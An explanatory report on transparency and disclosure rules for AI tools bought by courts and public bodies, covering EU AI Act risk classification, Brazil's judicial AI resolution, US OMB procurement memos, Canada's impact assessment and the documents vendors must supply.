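# Transparency requirements for AI tools procured by courts and public institutions

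## What courts and public bodies buy, and who needs to know how it works

Transparency requirements for AI tools oblige the companies that make and sell a tool, or the institution that uses it, to disclose how the tool works, how often it fails and where it is used. These requirements come from legislation such as the European Union's AI Act, government purchasing policies, individual contracts, and directions that courts issue for their own proceedings.

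Transparency rules matter for public institutions because they seldom build their own AI. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems, describes a marked shift from in-house development to buying, under procurement rules that governments designed for goods and basic services. A person whose lawsuit or benefit claim is processed with a purchased tool had no say in the purchase and usually cannot take the case to a different court.

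Three parties are responsible for disclosure. The *developer* trains the underlying AI model. The *vendor* sells the finished tool to the institution, and may be the developer, a firm that builds on the developer's model, or a reseller. The *deployer* is the court or public body that uses the tool.

### The kinds of tool

Most of the tools now entering courts are generative. They run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and produce new text in response to an instruction. Their best-known fault is *hallucination*, invented content that reads like fact. In legal work, it is often a citation to a case or statute that does not exist.

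Legal research is the most common use of AI among American federal judges. A typical product is Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which can draw on publisher Thomson Reuters' own collection of cases. This reduces the risk of fabricated citations, but *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) points out that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a court held, are harder to eliminate.

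Drafting tools take on more of the judge's own work. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot with Learned Hand, a start-up that sells an "AI clerk" for judges. The tool provides case summaries, research, analysis and drafting help, and links its outputs to the source material in the case file, according to the Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026). Six judges and their research attorneys use it, mainly in civil cases. The contract, worth roughly $314,000, also provides for tests in criminal, family and probate divisions, according to CalMatters reporting in LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*.

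Courts also use AI for more routine work, such as transcription and translation. A wrong word in a transcript becomes part of the record on which later judges rely. In the Australian state of Victoria, the County Court, the Magistrates' Court and the civil and administrative tribunal each ran their own pilot of AI transcription, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation*. European courts report using DeepL, a general commercial service, for translation.

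Case-sorting tools determine what happens to a file before a judge reads it. *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*, which the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted in December 2025, gives the example of a tool that compares incoming claims and picks out those that raise the same legal question, so that the court can resolve them uniformly. Similar tools could help allocate cases.

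Chatbots serve the public directly. The State Justice Institute reports that the Alaska court system worked with the National Center for State Courts, an American non-profit, on a generative chatbot that helps residents with the forms and procedures for probate, the settling of a dead person's estate.

Scores that predict a person's conduct predate language models and don't need them. COMPAS, an American risk assessment tool, estimates whether a person will reoffend. One analysis cited by LAist found that COMPAS was more likely to label Black people as a risk than white people with a similar record.

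### How much courts use them

Two surveys give the best available picture of AI use in courts, but both need careful interpretation. In one, CEPEJ asked members of its European Cyberjustice Network about generative AI in October 2025. It approached 43 member states and reports 33 respondents, 46% of whom confirmed that courts used such tools. Of those, 74% mentioned off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT or DeepL, and 52% mentioned customised ones (respondents could name both). The most frequent uses were summarising documents and other editorial help. No respondent mentioned using generative AI to produce numerical estimates of legal outcomes.

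A "yes" in this survey means that some court in the country uses generative AI, whether in a single pilot or a national system. The 46% figure is probably not based on one answer per state, since 15 of 33 respondents would be 45% and 16 would be 48%. It shows that use is widespread in Europe, but it is too rough to track growth.

The American survey has a stronger design. Jaitley and colleagues listed 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appellate judges and randomly sampled about 29% of each group. They emailed these 502 judges in December 2025, and 112 responded. More than 60% had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of them. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most used, by 38.4% of respondents, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT. Two judges said they used AI to make decisions,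 and five said they used it to inform decisions.

Although the judges were selected at random, only 22% responded, so the results may be biased. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to answer, or judges who use it may have preferred to keep quiet, and nobody knows which effect was larger. The stated margin of error, about nine points either way, accounts only for chance. Only six appellate judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appellate courts. The survey also didn't define "AI", which seems to have affected the answers. When a later question asked about tasks instead of named products, 51% of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the tools. Depending on the wording, somewhere between half and 60% of the federal judges who responded have used AI for work.

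For state courts, where most American judges sit, the evidence is weaker. The Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells AI tools to courts, runs a yearly survey with the National Center for State Courts. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports that 17% of 443 respondents in 2025 said their court used generative AI. The Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) reports that just over 10% of 116 respondents a year later said their court had integrated AI into its operations. The two questions differ, so the numbers do not show a decline. More usefully, the 2026 survey found that an overwhelming majority of respondents already used AI in their own work, mostly public services such as ChatGPT. One judge who had lost a clerk to funding problems combined AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare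 them with case law.

Rules tied to procurement don't easily cover an employee's use of a free chatbot, because the court has signed no contract for it, received no documentation and done no testing.

### From developer to courtroom

Even a proper purchase gives the institution only part of the information that exists about a tool. Learned Hand combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a court that buys from this one vendor also relies on three developers, which in turn rely on data suppliers, chip makers and cloud companies. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Their map is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals, so a court that wants to know who contributed to its tool has to ask.

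The vendor may not know everything that went into its tool either. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models the chain as a directed graph, in which each point is a model or dataset and each arrow leads to something an organisation made from it. An organisation typically knows the components it used directly, and sometimes the components behind those, but it cannot see further back or see connections between its own suppliers. For example, a vendor may adapt a model with a dataset without knowing that the dataset derives from the model's original training data. The finished tool may then be overconfident on the overlapping material, and the vendor has no reason to look for the problem.

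Inspecting the finished tool does not recover the information lost along the supply chain. Hopkins and colleagues compare an AI system to a soup because its components blend, making their individual effects hard to separate. They also show, with formal results and experiments, that explanations of a system's output become less faithful as the chain grows longer and wider. A developer can later update its model and change how the vendor's product behaves, and the vendor may be unable to reverse the effect.

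A language model also receives a *system prompt*, a standing text, usually hidden from the user, that tells it how to behave. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that each organisation in the supply chain can add its own prompt and can see only its own. If the tool starts to treat one group worse than another, the vendor cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination.

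*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk may arise from the interaction of several firms' technologies and stay hidden until the final user puts the system into operation. Even if every supplier disclosed everything it knew, the buyer would not learn of such a risk beforehand.

Vendors sometimes cite trade secrecy to avoid disclosing algorithms, training data and decision logic, and buyers often lack the expertise to evaluate a system or negotiate with a large technology firm, according to *Fairness Theatre*. Low-cost purchases, subscriptions and donations can also add AI features to existing software without triggering a review. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which American public agencies had little insight into the AI they had bought.

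### Four audiences for disclosure

"Transparency" is too vague a demand to put in a contract or a statute, because the people who want it want different things.

The buyer needs to know whether the tool works on the institution's own cases and in its language. A developer's model card describes how a model was made and tested, but contains little information about the product built on it. The Michigan Supreme Court had more evidence. Before it signed a contract, pilot users compared the tool's output with the court's own work from past cases, according to a press release by the vendor, Learned Hand (2025). Los Angeles officials would not describe in detail how they will decide whether the same company's tool is safe for criminal and family cases. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results when LAist ran the story.

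Judges and officials who use an AI tool need to know when to distrust it. An average accuracy figure is little help in judging a particular answer. CEPEJ recommends that judges learn the areas in which these models tend to fail and the kinds of query that do not suit them, but in the federal survey 45.5% of judges said their court administration had offered no AI training. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a legal memo. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake, and the judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

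To contest a result, the person affected must know that a tool played a part, what went into it, what came out and who checked the output. CEPEJ asks for traceable reasoning, equal access for all parties to AI-generated outputs, and explanations that people without technical training can follow. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts, both testing Learned Hand, refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know the tool is being tried on their cases. A Los Angeles spokesperson said the tests use motions already decided, though the contract allows live cases.

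The public needs something simpler, a list of the tools in use, their purposes and their prices. In California, journalists had to assemble such a list through public records requests. Of the 51 superior courts that had replied, roughly a dozen said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. Some Los Angeles judges first heard of their court's contract at a presentation by colleagues, a month after the pilot began.

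Source code would help few of these audiences, although people who distrust an AI tool often ask for it. A language model's code sets out how the computation runs, but the model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers fixed in training, and then from the system prompts. A vendor that rents access to another company's model has no code for that model to disclose. Few buyers could evaluate the code, and a judge reviewing a draft order could do nothing with it. The case for disclosing code is strongest for a simple score that adds up weighted factors, because an expert working for the affected person can recompute the result and find a mistake. But finding a racial disparity of the kind reported for COMPAS requires data to compare the scores of many people.

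### Why courts write their own rules

Governments have begun to meet some of these needs with rules for their own departments, but those rules usually do not bind courts, mainly because of judicial independence. The state is a party to many cases, and a ministry that chose the software judges use to read case files would gain influence over the outcomes. The Victorian Law Reform Commission reports that the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers has therefore recommended that judges decide whether to use AI and which tools to use.

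The other reason is separate administration, which varies from place to place. In Victoria, a statute gives the head of each court power over that court's business, and since 2014 an independent body, Court Services Victoria, has supplied the technology that a government department used to provide. The state's guideline on generative AI does not apply to the courts or Court Services Victoria. Most other Australian jurisdictions keep court administration inside a government department. In New Zealand, the Ministry of Justice runs the courts' IT under a strategy that sets out how the ministry and the judges work together.

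Courts differ in how far they regulate their own use of AI. California's Judicial Council requires every court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on it. Arizona's court administration must keep a list of approved and prohibited tools. Connecticut's judicial branch takes an annual inventory of its AI systems and sorts them by risk. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, AI use by court staff "should not be discouraged" if it meets legal and ethical standards. Victoria's courts were independent of the government's rules, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission knew of none that had an AI policy, although Court Services Victoria was preparing one for its staff.

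Even when courts have a separate administration, judges may not choose the tools. Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Los Angeles court's technology advisory committee, told CalMatters that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations, and that she had only recently learned that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. Departmental guidelines cannot bind courts, but legislatures can do so by statute. The European Union has done this with its AI Act, which classes tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk.

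## How a tool's classification decides which duties apply

Most transparency duties for AI tools, such as documenting, testing or explaining them, apply only to tools whose uses fall in a class that a legislature or government has defined as risky. In the European Union, the vendor of a high-risk system must give the deployer, such as a court, instructions for use and design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. The vendor of a tool outside that class has almost none of these duties, although a few rules, such as the requirement to mark AI-generated content, apply more widely. A court therefore needs to know a tool's class to know what to expect from the vendor.

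### The European test for court tools

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. Several concern public bodies in general, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits or examining asylum applications. Point 8(a) is specific to courts and covers AI systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case.

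The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, contains the most detailed reading of this entry. The Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives 23 July as the end of the consultation and still lists formal adoption as a future step. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. Even once adopted, the guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

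Under the draft, classification starts with the intended user. Courts and tribunals are judicial authorities, but bodies that administer the courts and regulators such as data protection authorities are not. A court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, but the parties' lawyers never are. An AI research assistant sold to judges can therefore be high-risk while a similar product sold to law firms is not.

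Classification next depends on what the tool helps the judge do. The Act joins research and application with "and", but the Commission considers either one sufficient. Under the Commission's test, the tool must go beyond retrieval by assigning a meaning, resolving an ambiguity or drawing legal conclusions. A tool that analyses the facts of a case and selects the relevant precedents falls within point 8(a), while a search engine that searches a database by keyword or area of law does not.

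The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page of worked examples, applies this test to common court tools. Software that drafts judgments is high-risk, even if it only fills in templates for small claims. Transcription, chronologies of the evidence, anonymisation and chatbots that explain court procedure are out of scope. Software that assigns cases to judges by specialisation and workload is also out of scope, although that could change if it also assesses whether the court has jurisdiction.

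Having a judge make the final decision does not change a drafting tool's class, although vendors often stress this point. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a vendor cannot use the presence of a human to argue that its system is not high-risk.

### Four ways out of the class

A tool that meets the test can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3). The vendor has to show that the tool is intended for one of four limited roles:

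- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as extracting the names of parties and witnesses so that a clerk can send summonses.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the style of a judgment that a judge has written.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
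- It prepares for an assessment, for example by sorting incoming claims into contract and inheritance cases.

The Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. A tool that sorts claims loses its exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, even when court staff check the recommendation. *Profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour, rules out all four exceptions.

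In one of the Commission's examples, a tool compares a judge's draft with the case file and flags factual questions that the draft has not addressed. The Commission exempts the tool as an improvement to completed work, provided that it does not suggest how to answer the questions. But flagging a question may well change the outcome even without a suggested answer, for example when a judge learns that the draft ignores an alibi.

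The vendor decides whether an exception applies, and there is no separate assessment of how much harm the tool could do. The vendor must document its reasoning before the tool goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation. The vendor must also register the exempted tool. A court considering an exempted tool could ask for the same documentation, which should already exist.

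### Why modules are judged together

Court software increasingly combines several functions, and a vendor could try to avoid the high-risk class by presenting each function separately. The Commission therefore treats the functions as a single system if their combined outputs materially influence an individual decision.

It gives the example of a tool for repetitive claims. One module extracts facts and groups similar cases, another searches earlier decisions for patterns of reasoning, and a third suggests text for the new decision. The first module would be exempt if sold alone, but it is not exempt in this tool because it contributes to the suggested decision. A procedural module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence the case. The same approach applies to AI agents that carry out a series of linked actions.

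### When the European duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The legislators cited delays with technical standards and national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, has come out.

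Systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 get more time. The Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly after that date. What matters is when the first unit of the same type and model went on sale, so a court could buy an unchanged product in 2029 and still receive a tool outside the new rules. For systems intended for public authorities, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030, when vendors and deployers must comply whether or not the design has changed. (The draft guidelines still give the old cut-off for existing systems, 2 August 2026.)

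Few tools built on language models stay unchanged for three years. Replacing the underlying model seems to be a significant change of design, but neither the amended article nor the recital explaining it settles this. A court that buys before December 2027 should ask the vendor which updates it would treat as significant.

### Brazil's classes and bans

In Brazil, *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) of the National Council of Justice, which supervises the country's judiciary, makes each court responsible for classifying the AI tools it develops or contracts for. A national committee can change the classification on its own initiative or after a reasoned request.

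Article 10 bans some uses altogether. Courts may not use systems that rule out human review, that recognise emotions from biometric data, or that rank people by behaviour or social status to judge the plausibility of their claims or testimony. They also may not justify a decision with a system that predicts crime or reoffending from someone's traits or behaviour, so a Brazilian judge could not rely on a score like the one COMPAS produces.

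European law is less strict on this point. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists individual crime prediction among nine banned practices, but the ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Other assessments of reoffending are on the high-risk list. A tool that also draws on a person's criminal record could therefore be lawful in the EU, subject to the duties of a high-risk system.

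An annex to the Brazilian resolution lists five high-risk and eight low-risk purposes among the permitted uses. The high-risk purposes include assessing evidence in contested cases, interpreting facts as crimes, and reaching conclusive judgments on how the law applies to particular facts. The low-risk purposes include transcription, summarising documents, anonymisation, and producing text that helps a judge draft a decision. Several low-risk classifications are conditional. Transcription, for example, is low-risk when a responsible person does the final review.

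In Brazil, high-risk systems need regular audits, automatic records of their operation, plain-language documentation and an impact assessment. Low-risk systems need periodic review and registration. For a court that wants to buy a tool, the more important rule is that it may not use a private or externally developed language model for any high-risk purpose. This rules out most generative products now on sale for those purposes.

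### One court assistant under both systems

Suppose a vendor offers a single assistant that transcribes hearings, builds a chronology, summarises the parties' key arguments and drafts the reasons for judgment. The table shows how each function would be classified if sold alone, then how the whole product would be classified.

| Function | European Union (draft guidelines) | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
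| Transcribes hearings | Out of scope | Low-risk, if a responsible person does the final review |
| Builds a chronology | Out of scope, if it only organises the evidence | Low-risk, unless it assesses the evidence |
| Summarises key arguments | Probably high-risk | Low-risk, under human supervision |
| Drafts reasons | High-risk | Low-risk if the judge directs and finalises the text; high-risk if the tool reaches its own conclusions on the law and facts |
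| Whole assistant | High-risk, including the transcription that feeds the draft | Depends mainly on how the judge uses the drafting function |

The chronology is harder to classify than the European examples suggest. Suppose a witness dates a meeting to 3 March and an email dates it to 5 March. A tool that lists both dates with their sources is organising material, but one that picks a date has resolved an ambiguity, which is interpretation under the Commission's test. If a vendor demonstrates the tool on a file with no conflicting dates, the court would not see which kind of tool it is buying.

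The summary is also a borderline case. The Commission writes only that its conclusion on transcription "could be different" if a system summarises or selects the key arguments. Selection seems to be the important step, because the judge may never consider an argument that the summary leaves out.

In Europe, the drafting function makes the whole assistant one high-risk system, because the transcript and the chronology feed into it. The vendor's duties therefore extend to the accuracy of the transcription. If the court bought the same transcription software separately, it would be out of scope. The position is less clear if a court buys a transcriber from one vendor and a drafting tool from another and connects them. The European draft excludes functions that are separable and do not contribute to a high-risk purpose, but this transcriber would be separable and would contribute.

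Under the Brazilian resolution, the same software can fall into either class depending on how a judge uses it. An assistant is producing supporting text if the judge has already decided to grant a claim and asks it to write up the reasons, but the judge is asking for a conclusive judgment if they upload the file and ask who should win. The resolution has no rule on combined modules. However, courts must consider potential as well as intended uses, so a cautious court would classify the assistant by its riskiest likely use.

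If a Brazilian court classified the drafting function of a product like Learned Hand as high-risk, it could not use the product for drafting, because the product relies on other companies' models. Courts that want such a tool have a strong reason to call it low-risk, and the national committee's power to reclassify is the main check on them. The low-risk label also depends on the judge actually supervising the text. Logs can record that a judge used the tool, but they are poor evidence of how carefully the judge read the output.

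### The vendor's stated purpose

In Europe, a tool's classification depends on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use the vendor describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. How a court actually uses the tool does not decide its classification. This gives vendors an incentive to understate what their products do.

The Commission treats high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose tool's intended purpose if the vendor presents the tool as suitable for a wide range of work and does not consistently exclude those uses. Any exclusion has to be clear and consistent across all the vendor's materials, so a line in the terms of service excluding judicial work does not help a vendor whose marketing promotes the tool for that work.

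A vendor can still consistently exclude judicial work and sell the product to a court for office tasks. If the court then uses it to draft judgments, it may have changed the product's intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, whoever changes the intended purpose takes on the vendor's obligations. A court would struggle to meet these, since it would have to write technical documentation for a model that another company trained. This is a real risk because courts in Europe already use off-the-shelf chatbots. It is less clear what happens when one judge uses a product this way without the court's approval. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

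### Why transcription is left out

Even an honest description of a tool's purpose can leave a serious risk outside the class. Transcription software, for example, is out of scope, but if it drops the word "not" from a witness's answer, the judge may decide the case on testimony that the witness never gave.

The Commission acknowledges that inaccurate transcripts may affect fundamental rights, but does not think this makes the software high-risk. Its main reason is that point 8(a) concerns help with researching and interpreting facts and law, whereas transcription only records what people said. It also regards the work as largely clerical, and a recital of the Act excludes purely ancillary administrative tasks. Searching the transcript for when a topic came up does not change the classification. The Commission also describes the high-risk list as deliberately limited, to spare most systems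 an unnecessary burden.

This reading of the Act is convincing. If every tool whose errors could affect a judgment were high-risk, the class would include document scanners and electronic filing systems. But classification then depends on the kind of task a tool performs, and is a poor guide to how much damage an error can do. A court that tests only its high-risk tools will not test its transcription tool, one of the most consequential products it buys. Brazil's condition that a responsible person carry out the final review of a transcript is a simple safeguard that a European court could adopt in its own rules.

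### Classification by the agency in the United States and Canada

In the United States and Canada, the agency that uses a government tool classifies it. The classification depends on how the decisions the tool is used for affect people, regardless of the vendor's stated purpose.

In the United States, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. A use of AI is *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. As in the EU, a use can be high-impact even when a human oversees it. An agency must test a high-impact tool before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and give those affected a way to seek human review or appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the tool unless its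 chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The memorandum applies to executive agencies, including the immigration courts, which are part of the Department of Justice. It does not apply to the federal judiciary. The term "principal basis" is open to dispute, since an agency can argue that a score was only one of several factors in a decision.

Canada uses a points-based score instead of this kind of judgment. Under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Questions about the system, its data and the decision's effects produce a raw impact score, and questions about consultation and safeguards produce a separate mitigation score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the impact score. The final impact score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's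 level: up to 25% is level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV.

Duties increase with the level. Expert review begins at level II, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The directive covers administrative decisions by federal departments, not judges' decisions in cases. Its scoring makes a classification easier to check than a vendor's description of purpose, because readers can see which answers produced the result. But the department answers the questions about its own project, and the deduction for safeguards can lower the level. A system with a raw score of 55% would normally be at level III. Good enough answers about safeguards move it to level II, where it can make decisions without direct human involvement.

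## What vendors must hand over before a sale

A court choosing an AI tool needs documents that describe what the tool can do and where it fails. In the European Union, the vendor of a high-risk tool must give the deployer such a document, but most of the evidence behind it goes only to the authorities. American federal agencies must ask for a short list of documents when they buy a language model. Brazil makes its courts responsible for documenting high-risk tools, and the United Kingdom gives its departments optional questions to ask bidders.

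### Instructions for use in the European Union

The name "instructions for use" suggests a manual, but the document also has to report how well the system works. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026, lists the minimum contents:

- the vendor's identity and the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy the deployer can expect, the measure behind that figure, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it (the same goes for robustness and cybersecurity)
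- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- "when appropriate", how well the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant for
- "when appropriate", the input data it needs and other relevant facts about the training and test data
- where applicable, what the system offers to help explain its output, and how to interpret that output
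- the measures for human oversight
- any changes to the system that the vendor has planned in advance
- the computing power it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including software updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs

Good instructions for a tool that drafts judgments might state that the vendor tested it on civil cases in French, that 3% of its citations did not support the sentence they followed, and that it did worse on files with handwritten exhibits. A family court would then know that the vendor had not tested the tool on cases like its own, and a judge would know to read handwritten evidence personally.

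The vendor must name its measure of accuracy, but Article 13 doesn't specify which one to use. One vendor might count the citations that lead to a real case, and another might count those that support the draft. The first count will nearly always be higher, so a court that compares the two numbers could pick the worse product.

The words "when appropriate" weaken two of the items that courts most need. Article 13 does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so the vendor, who writes the instructions, decides first. The requirement to report performance for particular groups is especially open to dispute because it refers to people "on which the system is intended to be used". A vendor could argue that a drafting tool is used on files, not on people. That seems a poor reading when the files determine what happens to people, but the article does not rule it out.

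The instructions must accompany the system, but a vendor could comply by delivering them with the software after the court has signed the contract. A court that wants to compare products should therefore require the instructions in each bid. Until the duty begins for court tools in December 2027, courts have to ask for the instructions anyway.

### The file that goes to the authorities

The vendor of a high-risk system must also write a much longer technical file before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file is meant to show that the system complies with the Act. It is written for national authorities and notified bodies, which certify some kinds of high-risk system, and not for the buyer.

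The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a technical file that would be very useful to the buyer. The file must include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The vendor must describe where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The file also covers the main design choices and trade-offs, the measures of possible discriminatory impact, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the product after sale. If the vendor built on someone else's pre-trained model, it must explain how it used, integrated or modified the model.

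Two items in the file would help a court fill gaps in the instructions for use. The vendor must explain why its performance measures suit the system, which a court needs to know when two vendors measure accuracy differently. The file must also give the system's accuracy for specific people or groups. Article 13 requires this information in the instructions only "when appropriate". Annex IV does not add that qualifier, though it requires its contents only "as applicable". A vendor may therefore have group figures in its file that it left out of the instructions.

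A court could ask a vendor for the test reports, the group figures and the explanation of the measures without the design documents. Article 11 does not stop a vendor from sharing parts of the file, and these parts need not reveal how to build the product. The court relies on the tool every day, while an authority may never open the file on it. There are still reasonable grounds for keeping the full file from buyers, since it contains trade secrets and few courts employ anyone who could assess a system's architecture.

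Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, may give the required information in simplified form, using a template that the Commission must provide. The 2026 amendments extended this option to small mid-cap companies, the next size up. Some vendors of court tools are start-ups, so even the fuller file may be fairly short.

### What the vendor learns about the model underneath

A vendor can pass on only what it knows, and it depends on a language model's developer for much of that information. *Article 53* of the AI Act requires developers of *general-purpose AI models*, meaning models that can serve many different tasks, to prepare three sets of information for different recipients.

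The fullest set of documents describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes the evaluation results. The developer gives it to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Firms that intend to build the model into their own systems get a shorter set. The public gets a summary of the content used for training, which follows a template from the AI Office.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information a model's developer must give to firms building on it. This includes the model's intended tasks, the uses the developer accepts, the model's size, how much text it can take in at once, its licence and how to connect it to other software. Where applicable, it also includes the type and origin of the training and testing data and how the developer curated it. The annex does not mention accuracy figures, test results or known failures.

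Article 53 itself requires more than this minimum. The documents must give the vendor "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable the vendor to meet its own obligations under the Act. A vendor that has to tell a court how often its research tool invents citations could argue that it needs the developer's findings on hallucination. The developer could reply that the vendor should measure the error rate itself, because the rate depends on the finished tool, including the case-law database and prompts the vendor added.

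The developer is largely right about the error rate, but it has some information that the vendor cannot get by testing. If the model's training data already included the vendor's test cases, the tool will look more accurate than it is, and only the developer can check for this overlap. Annex XII requires only a general description of the data's type and origin, which would rarely show whether the test cases were included.

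The developer's duties to the vendor are also subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. They do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence whose parameters, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A vendor that builds on an exempt model can examine and test it freely but has no right to the developer's documents.

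The court receives only the public summary of the training content. If a product like Learned Hand, which combines models from three developers, went on sale to European courts, the vendor would be entitled to documents on all three models. Article 53 would not require anyone to give those documents to the court. The vendor would have to describe its use of the models in the technical file, but that file goes to the authorities.

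### What American agencies must request

The most specific US documentation rule for language models is in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 11 December 2025. The memo carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

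The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models the government buys. *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means that the developer does not deliberately build partisan judgments into the model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The documents agencies collect are meant to show whether a model complies with these principles.

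Agencies must request four things in every solicitation for a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises the training process, known risks and benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

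Most of this is a small burden for a large developer. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), an analysis by a law firm that advises government contractors, notes that many developers already publish at least some of the information and that the memorandum does not bar agencies from buying any particular model.

An agency that needs more information can use a second, longer list. It can ask what the vendor did to keep the model's answers factual, which system prompts tell the model how to handle incomplete or contradictory information, and which outputs the safety filters block. It can request the methods and results of bias tests, and benchmark scores that compare ambiguous with straightforward questions. It can also ask about any training done outside the United States and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's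 rules. Those rules appear to include the EU's AI Act and even the laws of American states.

Under the longer list, an agency can also ask a vendor that did not develop the model which controls it added, such as its own system prompt, filters or further training, but the agency is not required to ask. This information matters a great deal for court tools, because most of them are built on another company's model.

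The memorandum requires the agency to request the documents on the minimum list, but it does not require the vendor to have them. OMB notes that few vendors produce all three kinds of card. The agency must still obtain enough information to judge whether the model complies with the principles. A vendor without a system card could try to satisfy the agency with other evidence.

OMB also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Agencies lose little by this, since most buyers could learn nothing about accuracy from weights or source code. Test results are more useful and much less sensitive.

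Agencies that buy through a reseller or integrator may receive less information. OMB accepts that what is available depends on how close the vendor is to the developer and whether the developer is willing to cooperate. Agencies should take this into account when they apply the requirements. The rule is therefore weakest when the buyer knows least to begin with. Crowell & Moring advise vendors to review their agreements with resellers and integrators and to pass the duties on to subcontractors and component suppliers. That would help because a developer that has promised the documents to its reseller can no longer decline to provide them.

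Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gave contracting officers instructions for applying the memorandum. In October, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon had sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the same two principles. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has written its own AI contract language, with an effective date of 19 October according to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026). Unless OMB extends it, M-26-04 will expire on 11 December 2027, nine days after the European duties for court tools begin.

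### How the general purchasing memorandum differs

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, is OMB's earlier and broader guidance on buying AI. It applies to many kinds of AI systems, including those that produce scores without a language model. Its documentation rule is less strict and encourages agencies, "where appropriate", to give priority to obtaining documents that make a system transparent and explainable and that let the agency track its performance.

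The rule is firmer for uses that could be high-impact under M-25-21, where the agency must tell vendors which documents it will reasonably need. For example, it should require enough information to complete the mandatory impact assessment. M-25-22 does not list this information, so an agency with no AI specialist has to work out what to ask for.

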